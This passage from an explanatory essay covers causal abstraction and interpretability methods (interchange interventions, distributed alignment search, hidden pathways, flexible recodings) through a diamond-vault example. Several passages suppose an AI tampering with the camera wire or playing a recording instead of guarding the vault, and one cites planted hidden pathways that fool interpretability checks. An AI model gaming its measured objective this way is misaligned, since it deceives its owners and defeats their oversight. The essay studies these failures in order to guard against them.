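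*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) objects to a cruder version of this idea, which selects the cases where the total has the desired value. Selecting cases this way "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention", because any hidden common causes still affect the selected cases. The objection doesn't apply to Zhu and colleagues' theorem, because they redraw only the components of the cause and let everything else respond. The theorem also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

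The choice of implementation can reverse the sign of an effect. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that increasing a total can have a negative estimated effect even when each component has a positive effect, if increasing the total means reducing one of the components. Suppose one dose of a strong medicine adds five years of life and one dose of a weak medicine adds one year. A patient who switches from one strong dose to two weak ones takes more doses but loses three years.

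People learn about a total's effects mostly from cases where its parts come in the usual mix. An AI that raises the total in the easiest way may change that mix, so what people learned may no longer apply. The same problem would arise if the AI lowered people's body mass index by whatever means was easiest.

### Reading the actions in the vault

The rules that avoid the circle don't settle what the AI's actions count as in the vault, because they don't separate the good translation from the bad ones. The object translation reads D off the atoms, the signal translation reads it off the wire, and the picture translation reads it off the screen. The table shows whether the human model is valid for the translated variables if people or the AI can change the atoms, the wire and the screen, alone or together. It assumes that the diamond is sometimes in the vault and sometimes not when nobody intervenes,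 and that the list includes every setting of D and V.

| How to decide what an action counts as | Object | Signal | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular interpretation | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Only perfect interventions | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Each variable separately | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Only the simplest action (fewest changes to the AI model) | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| What people take each action to be | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

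The picture translation does best under the single-variable rule. It sets both D (the diamond) and V (the video) to what is on the screen, so no action can change one without the other, and V always follows D, as the model requires. Jørgensen and colleagues give an even more trivial example: a representation that is always 0 has a valid causal model under any reasonable interpretation. They conclude that validity alone doesn't make a representation interesting.

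The first four rules depend only on the values of D and V that each translation produces and on how complicated the actions are. Under the signal translation, playing a recording on the wire makes D equal to 1 and the video shows a diamond, just as the human model predicts for putting the diamond in the vault. The last rule excludes this translation because people have already decided that playing a recording changes the video and leaves the diamond where it is. That information isn't in the list of human-level interventions, even when the list contains every setting of D and V.

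So the owners have to agree on the implementations as well. One source of agreement is knowledge of how the system works. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a box with a row of dials showing voltages and a row of knobs. Someone who opens the box and follows the wires may be able to tell which knob sets which voltage. Someone who only watches the dials has to assume a causal model first, which is circular. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that opening the box helps much in general, because following the wires from the knobs to the voltages is no easier than following the wires between the voltages. Some variables also have no equivalent of wires to follow, so economists could inspect the whole economy and still disagree about which policies count as interventions on the gross national product.

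The owners could also talk only about the knobs, listing "carry the diamond out by the door" and "splice a recording into the wire" and never mentioning D ← 0. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that this avoids the problem but means giving up on understanding what happens inside the box. It would also leave the AI without guidance about knobs the owners haven't listed.

Scientists mostly rely on a shared sense of what a proper experiment looks like. The owners of the diamond could rely on it too, since hardly anyone thinks that a recording counts as returning a diamond. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this consensus extends to AI systems. They describe a case in which a language model proposes an experiment, a human scientist carries it out, and the model then judges whether a causal theory has failed. The model and the scientist may have different ideas of what it means to change only one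 thing, and neither may notice.

They give an example closer to human values. Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings of its answers, or by training it to follow written principles. Nobody has an established intuition about whether these are two implementations of one intervention, or about which of the model's other traits may change. If "honesty ← high" were on a list of human-level interventions, the developers would have to answer both questions before using it in a test.

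## Interventions inside neural networks

In an artificial neural network, a researcher can set any neuron's activation (the number it passes on) and observe the exact effects, so Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald's regress about actions stops there. The network is the AI model, and the human model is an algorithm that a person proposes to describe how the network works. Researchers can therefore test which translations a given list of interventions allows.

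### Copying a value from one run into another

Their usual tool is the interchange intervention. The Stanford AI Lab explains it on its blog with a network that adds three numbers perfectly and has three hidden neurons, L₁, L₂ and L₃. Correct sums don't reveal how the network adds. One guess is that it adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S, keeps the third number separately, and then adds the two. A researcher who suspects that L₃ carries S can test this in four steps:

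1. Run the network on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. The output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6], and record the activation of L₃.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace the activation of L₃ with the recorded one and let the output respond.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source input, so the algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14. Compare this with the network's output.

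Other guesses about L₃ predict other outputs.

| What L₃ carries | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 9 |

The researcher doesn't need to know how L₃ encodes the number 9. Whatever activation L₃ has on [4, 5, 6] counts as S = 9, because S is 9 when the algorithm gets the same input. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, the list includes every possible value of S, from 0 to 18. It doesn't include every possible setting of L₃, which could be set to a million or −2.7, because the test uses only activations that arise on some input.

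### Geiger and colleagues' definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that much of this work relies on. It is Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformation without probabilities, in the version that lets both maps, τ and ω, be undefined for some inputs. The agreement test must succeed for every AI-level intervention that ω translates. In an interchange test, τ is undefined for any intermediate activation that no input produces. This matters little when a scientist is testing a hypothesis about a network, but an AI would have no value to assign to such states.

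Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions, which they call interventionals, that turn a variable's old equation into a new one. They do this because a network often spreads one concept over many neurons that each help carry other concepts, so fixing a neuron's value disturbs several concepts at once. In one of their examples, an interventional changes only one digit of a variable that holds a whole number. If it sets the tens digit to 5, the new equation gives 352 where the old one gave 372, and 8,159 where the old one gave 8,119. No intervention of the form X ← x can do this, because the new value depends on the old one.

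Without further limits, an interventional could be any function that turns one model into another with the same variables, so it might not isolate a real part of the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions on some new set of variables. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. Changing digits meets both conditions, with each digit treated as a new variable.

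For trained networks, researchers commonly use distributed alignment search. This method searches for a rotation of a layer's activations that puts a variable such as S in one part of the result and the rest in another. The researcher then copies only the part carrying S from one run to another. The search adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

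Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues work through the example of a network that sees two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Copying the result for one pair takes a base input and a source input, so there are 81² = 6,561 such interventions. Copying both results takes a base input and two source inputs, which gives 81³ = 531,441. They set the network's weights by hand to follow the obvious algorithm, and its output matches the algorithm's after every intervention.

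This score is weaker than the agreement test because it compares only outputs, while the agreement test compares whole states. A variable that never affects the output can be matched to anything without lowering the score. For example, the mood of Anna's ghosts affects nothing in her model, so an algorithm that included it would score just as well wherever in the network a researcher located the mood, even if the mood was the only thing Anna cared about.

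### One implementation or all of them

A researcher could implement the intervention S ← 9 by copying L₃ from any of 100 source inputs, because ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and the third digit can be anything. A definition can require all of these implementations to give the predicted result, as Geiger and colleagues' does, or only one.

Suppose L₃ actually carries the sum of all three numbers. Copying it from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] then gives 15 instead of the predicted 14, which exposes the mistake. But copying it from [4, 5, 5] gives 14. Any source with the same third number as the base gives the predicted output, so the false guess passes if a researcher may choose a new source for each run. It fails if every source has to work, because 90 of the 100 sources give the wrong output.

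A scientist who decides how to carry out an intervention may need only one good implementation. An AI acting on human values would choose the implementation itself, as in the example of the diets that raise total cholesterol, so the human model has to be right about every implementation the AI might use.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen asks for only one implementation in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post. In the puzzle, a model has two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal, but only X₁ affects the output, X₅. The question is whether the human model's single input, Y₁, may stand for X₂.

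Suppose the intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, X₅ copies X₃, and X₂ affects nothing. In the human model, Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The translation Y₁ = X₂, Y₂ = X₃, Y₃ = X₅ matches Y₁ to the wrong input, X₂ instead of X₁. The list of interventions includes those on the intermediate variable, and X₃ ← x implements Y₂ ← x.

| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Translated state (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) | Human model's prediction |
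|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | X₃ ← 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | X₃ ← 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | None | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The wrong translation passes on the first four rows and fails on the last, where the inputs differ. Requiring every implementation to work wouldn't change this, because each intervention here has only one implementation. The right translation, Y₁ = X₁, passes on all five rows.

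Jørgensen argues that correct predictions on equal inputs are not enough to make the human model a good abstraction, because researchers study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do with new inputs, and a model that credits X₂ has the mechanism wrong.

A commenter replied that the problem is much more general. For any finite set of inputs and any abstraction that holds on them, someone can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on one more, so adding inputs never settles the matter for good. Jørgensen agreed, and added that researchers need assumptions that rule out such networks and should think harder about what those assumptions are. But Jørgensen's complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the original inputs.

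Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only on narrow sets of inputs, because networks learn mechanisms that almost always work but fail on inputs designed to fool them. Such an explanation should state its condition, here X₁ = X₂. Jørgensen agreed that the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation good.

When human values are transferred, a stated condition helps only if it will keep holding. The diamond's owners could accept the picture translation on the condition that the screen matches the vault, but an AI that can tamper with the wire can break that condition.

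### States that no input produces

An interchange intervention copies values that real inputs produce, but the resulting combination may be one that no input produces. Suppose a network that adds three digits has one neuron for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. A researcher could copy 0 into the first neuron from the input [0, 0, 0] and 18 into the second from [0, 9, 9]. No input produces both values, because a first sum of 0 means the middle digit is 0, so the second sum is at most 9.

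Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that when an intervention copies part of one input's activations into another's, it is hard to avoid leaving the network's natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and two inputs produce the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the second coordinate of the second point into the first gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough copying, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. The researchers also measured three common intervention methods in real networks, including a version of distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

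Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the output of later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that natural inputs don't activate. They show this in a network with four inputs and three hidden units that classifies an example as A if any hidden unit is active and as B otherwise. Natural examples of A activate the first or second hidden unit but never the third.

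The intervention adds the average difference between the A and B activations to an example of B, to test whether this turns it into an A. One of the two B examples then activates the first unit, as a natural A might, while the other activates only the third unit. The output is A in both cases, as the researcher predicted, but in the second case the network produces it through a route it never otherwise uses. When Grant and colleagues move this second example back into the range of natural A activations, the output is no longer A.

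Grant and colleagues propose penalising interventions that produce activations far from those natural inputs produce. In a simulated task with ten classes, training a rotation on this penalty instead of on the network's outputs cut the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The rotations trained on the penalty also transferred better to held-out classes. They caution that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

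Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well closeness works as a safeguard. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

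When the planted pathways worked through unusual activity in single neurons, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. The successes that depended on planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier noun, two standard distance measures were worse than chance at telling the two kinds of success apart. A designer who limited the list to interventions that look natural at the point of copying would therefore keep many of the bad ones.

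Penalizing unnatural activity later in the network worked better. In GPT-2, the smallest of the four models, the penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, except when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the most obvious signal in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of the successes at matching verbs to subjects then depended on such neurons (49 of 154 in one version of the test). Their check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that combined individually normal activations in unusual ways, so the low figures for unmodified models are only partly reassuring.

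Whether the list of interventions should include those that produce unnatural states depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a network works today has good reason to leave them out. But "natural" in these experiments means natural for a particular set of prompts, and an AI that carries out unusual plans will encounter situations outside that set. A translation of values has to work for the activations those situations produce, even if they look unnatural now.

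### Translations that fit untrained networks

The list also constrains the abstraction less if the translation is very flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation in distributed alignment search with an arbitrary reversible recoding of each layer's activations. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an input-restricted abstraction of every network that solves the task. "Input-restricted" means that, unlike in strong abstraction, the tests allow only settings that inputs can produce. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that each layer has activations leading to every possible output.

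Roughly, the proof works because the recoding can give each input a unique code. If a researcher replaces part of one input's code with part of another's, the mixed code belongs to no input. The recoding can turn mixed codes into any activations, so it turns each into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The same kind of freedom let 64 translations pass in the vault. Requiring every listed implementation to work doesn't help, because the recoding can be fitted to all of them.

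Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer can find such recodings in practice. They used a small three-layer network on a numerical version of the task with two pairs. With a rotation, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results are hard to find there, but with a flexible recoding it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible recoding also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

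The experiment was repeated with the Pythia language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and chooses a name accordingly. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible recoding matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the match was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations came close to this only once training had finished.

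The flexible recodings did fail one test, with low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues scored them on names not used for fitting. New inputs exposed the false match, as they did in the puzzle with equal inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a recoding exists for the listed interventions, not that it will work for others.

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, but this could miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store concepts this way, though at the time nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. It treats choosing between linear and non-linear maps as part of choosing which operations on the network may count as evidence for an abstraction. A non-linear map permits copying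 operations that a rotation doesn't, so allowing non-linear maps also changes which interventions are available.

Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can join causally unrelated features into a "parasite", a pathway that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible linear map than a rotation, the subject's gender could appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps for tasks where simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether each pathway they find is a parasite.

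## Weighting interventions instead of listing them

Interchange intervention accuracy is a percentage, so a researcher can accept an algorithm that agrees with a network on 95% of interventions and ignore the other 5%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) likewise describes the usual practice as measuring agreement over a distribution of interventions. The exact agreement test is stricter, because it rules out a translation for a single mismatch on the list, however small the mismatch or odd the intervention. Anyone who accepts less than perfect agreement must decide how to measure a mismatch and how much weight to give each intervention.

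### Measuring the mismatch

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue that the coarse models scientists use are nearly always slightly wrong, so an exact test would reject most of them. They choose a distance d between human-level states and apply it to the two results of the agreement test. In the earlier notation, the distance between the models is

min over β of max over u and i of d(τ(M(u, i)), H(β(u), ω(i))).

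The maximum is the largest gap between the human model's prediction and what happens, across all background conditions and allowed interventions. The minimum is taken over the ways of matching the two models' background conditions, so the distance uses the most favourable match. The distance is zero exactly when the human model is a τ-abstraction in the old sense.

The choice of d depends on what people care about. In one example, a researcher who doesn't care about predicting gender gives it a weight of zero, while another gives height a weight of zero. The diamond's owners would presumably give the diamond more weight than the video.

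Geiger and colleagues generalize this with a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. In their example, the fine model adds whole numbers and the coarse model adds only multiples of ten. Rounding down turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, although the true sum, 42, rounds to 40. The coarse model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. Over all 100 pairs, the average error is 4.5 and the worst case is 10.

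### A room at 70 degrees

Someone could bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by heating half of it to 150°F and cooling the other half to −10°F, but hardly anyone means this by "set the temperature". Judging an abstraction by its worst case gives this action as much weight as turning on a heater, so the ordinary concept of room temperature looks useless.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern discuss a similar room with one superheated corner. They argue that the point of an abstraction is often to leave out such cases, as when people apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. People also tend to know something about how an intervention works. For example, if the heater has a fan that circulates the air, an even temperature is by far the most likely result.

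An intervention distribution gives the probability that a human-level intervention was implemented in each possible way. The error for "temperature ← 70" is then an average over ways of heating the room, weighted by their probabilities. If the human model is 80 degrees off in the half-frozen room, and one room in a million reaches 70°F that way, this case adds only 0.00008 degrees to the average error.

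However, they still take the maximum over human-level interventions, so a rare intervention counts as much as a common one. An unusual way of carrying out a common intervention counts for little. Later authors often average over both the interventions and the ways of carrying them out.

### The vault with a faulty camera

In the vault example, the choice between worst case and average can decide which translation is better. The candidates are the object translation (D from the atoms) and the signal translation (D from the wire). People's own reading of each action again fixes ω. The numbers below are illustrative.

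Suppose the camera sometimes glitches, so that the wire and screen go blank even though the diamond is in the vault. The human model doesn't include glitches and still sets V = D. An error about the diamond counts as 1 and an error about the video as 0.1. The diamond is in the vault every morning, but on one day in 1,000 a thief takes it and plays a recording on the wire.

| What happens | Days in 1,000 | Object translation's error | Signal translation's error |
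|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the camera works | 940 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but the camera glitches | 49 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Someone carries the diamond out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief takes it and plays a recording | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Worst case** | | **0.1** | **1** |
| **Average** | | **0.0049** | **0.001** |

On a day with a glitch, the object translation gives a diamond in the vault and a blank video, a combination the human model never predicts. The signal translation gives no diamond and a blank video, which the human model predicts when nobody has left a diamond in the vault. The definition allows β to match a glitch to such a day, so the signal translation's error about the diamond gives it a perfect score on days with a glitch.

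The object translation is ten times better in the worst case, but the signal translation is about five times better on average. The object translation would also be better on average if disguised thefts happened more than about five times in 1,000 days.

The mixed rule gives a third result, which depends on how often disguised thefts use the wire. A thief can also disguise the theft by painting a diamond on the screen, and then the signal translation is right. If one disguised theft in ten uses the wire, the signal translation's error for "the diamond is gone and the video shows one" is 0.1. The object translation's largest error is about 0.005, for doing nothing, so the rule selects it however rare thefts are. If only one disguised theft in 1,000 uses the wire, the signal translation's error falls to 0.001 and the rule selects that translation instead.

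### An epidemic model fitted without lockdowns

Weights also matter when researchers fit a coarse model to data. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues fitted fast substitutes, called surrogates, for a slow epidemic simulation. In the simulation, people live on a grid and catch the disease from their neighbours. Each is susceptible, infected or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A surrogate tracks only how many people are in each group, and τ computes these totals.

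Dyer and colleagues minimise the average error over a distribution of interventions rather than the maximum error, because policymakers care more about some interventions, such as cheaper or more feasible ones. They fitted each surrogate twice. The first fit gave equal weight to every setting of the infection rate, the other rates and the initial number of cases, but included no lockdowns. The second added lockdowns, which set the infection rate to zero for about five time steps. They tested both fits on new runs from each set of interventions. The figures are average squared errors in the paper's units (medians of five repeats).

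| Surrogate | Longer list: fitted without lockdowns | Longer list: fitted with lockdowns | No lockdowns: fitted without lockdowns | No lockdowns: fitted with lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 49.4 | 3.48 | 2.95 | 4.13 |
| Epidemic equations plus neural network | 18.5 | 3.35 | 2.52 | 3.59 |
| Epidemic equations alone | 22.4 | 8.15 | 4.36 | 18.4 |

Fitting with lockdowns cut the errors on the longer list to between a fourteenth and about a third of their size. In the simulation, any lockdown reduces infections. In all five repeats, the neural network fitted without lockdowns predicted that some lockdown would be worse than none, and in one repeat it predicted that having no lockdown was the best policy. None of the surrogates fitted with lockdowns predicted that having no lockdown was best.

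Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on runs without lockdowns minor, which is fair for the first two surrogates, but the third's error more than quadrupled. The third is the most relevant to translation because its equations have no adjustable parts. Fitting could change only ω, which maps rates on the grid to rates in the equations. So with the same coarse model and the same τ, different weights produced a different interpretation of the same interventions.

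They call the first kind of fit "observational". In a footnote to an earlier version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), they concede that the name is inaccurate, since both kinds use interventions and differ only in the weights. Using the short list is equivalent to giving lockdowns a weight of zero.

### Whose weights

One option is to weight interventions by how often they happen. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) describes a practical setting in which interventions come from distributions that reflect how likely they are. This suits human concepts because people form them from what usually happens, and their models are probably most accurate in those cases. "Temperature", for example, is a useful idea because the air in a room usually mixes. But frequency is also why the signal translation won in the vault example, and the owners presumably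 bought a security system for the one day in 1,000.

Weighting interventions by how readily people imagine them would help somewhat, since the owners of a vault think about thieves far more often than thieves visit. A recording on the wire might still get little weight, because people are slow to think of such crimes. Vivid beliefs would also count for too much. Anna thinks about her ghosts every day, so the test would heavily weight changes in their mood.

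A third option is to weight interventions by how much is at stake. The distance already counts an error about the diamond as worse than one about the video, but the stakes also depend on the error's consequences. For example, an AI that misses a theft doesn't call the police. If the owners count the day of the theft at least five times as heavily as an ordinary day, the object translation has the lower weighted error. They don't need to know whether the right factor is 50 or 5,000, which makes the weighting more practical.

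Stakes are harder to use for interventions that people don't understand. The owners can say that a disguised theft would be terrible, but they can't say how bad a change in the computer's memory would be unless they know what it does to the diamond. For very rare disasters, the weight is a tiny probability multiplied by a huge harm, and people's estimates of both may be little better than guesses.

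### For and against the worst case

The worst-case error can be computed without probabilities, and it reflects any disaster on the list, however rare. The average error can hide one. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate may capture one or more interventions poorly even when the average error is low. They prove that if the average error is at most m, the chance that an intervention drawn from the chosen distribution has an error of at least ε is at most m/ε. For the signal translation, the chance of an error of 1 is therefore at most 0.001, which is exactly the probability of the day of the theft.

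That guarantee covers only interventions drawn from the same distribution, and an AI that acts on a translation changes the distribution. An AI that used the signal translation might play a recording every day instead of guarding the vault, and the translation's average error would then rise from 0.001 towards 1. This seems to be the best argument for judging translations by their worst-case error when human values are at stake, because the low average error was the reason for choosing this translation.

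Averages can also hide where a model fails. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether three kinds of AI agent learn accurate models of simple physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. They define a faithful model as one that agrees with the real system for every state and every action, but they compute their score on 1,000 episodes of random actions. On the cart, prediction errors were larger at high speeds, where the system changes fastest. Some agents earned high rewards even though their models predicted poorly, so good results on a task did not show that the predictions were accurate.

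The argument against using the worst case is that it can stop distinguishing good translations from bad ones. Suppose the AI model also represents fire, and a chemist burns the diamond inside the sealed vault. The carbon atoms are still there as gas, so the object translation still reports a diamond. The camera shows no diamond, so the signal translation correctly reports that it is gone. Both translations then have a worst case of 1, although the object translation fails when a chemist burns the diamond and the signal translation fails when a thief uses a well-known trick.

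If the owners repaired the object translation by requiring the atoms to form a diamond, someone could find another odd case. Human models contain enough mistakes that even the best available translation may have the largest possible error somewhere. The half-frozen room raises the same problem. A person who rejected every concept that fails in some contrived situation would have no concepts left.

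In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) average over interventions but take the worst case over probability distributions of the background conditions within a chosen distance of the observed distribution. A distance of zero gives roughly the exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues, and an unlimited distance approaches Beckers and Halpern's uniform ones.

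In simulations with linear equations, this method did slightly worse than an ordinary fit when conditions stayed the same and better as they changed. On heavily corrupted images of coloured digits, its average error was 215, compared with about 22,200 for the same kind of fit without the worst-case step. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 320, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

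Felekis and colleagues average over interventions to keep the computation practical, but one could treat the weights on interventions in the same way. In the vault, the owners might say that disguised thefts happen on one day in 1,000 now but could become as common as one day in 100. At that limit, the object translation is better, with an average error just under 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the signal translation. It remains better despite the fire as long as the owners set a low enough limit on fires. They would have to set both limits by judging what an AI might do, and a limit of one day in 100 is reasonable only if something other than the translation keeps the AI away from the wire.
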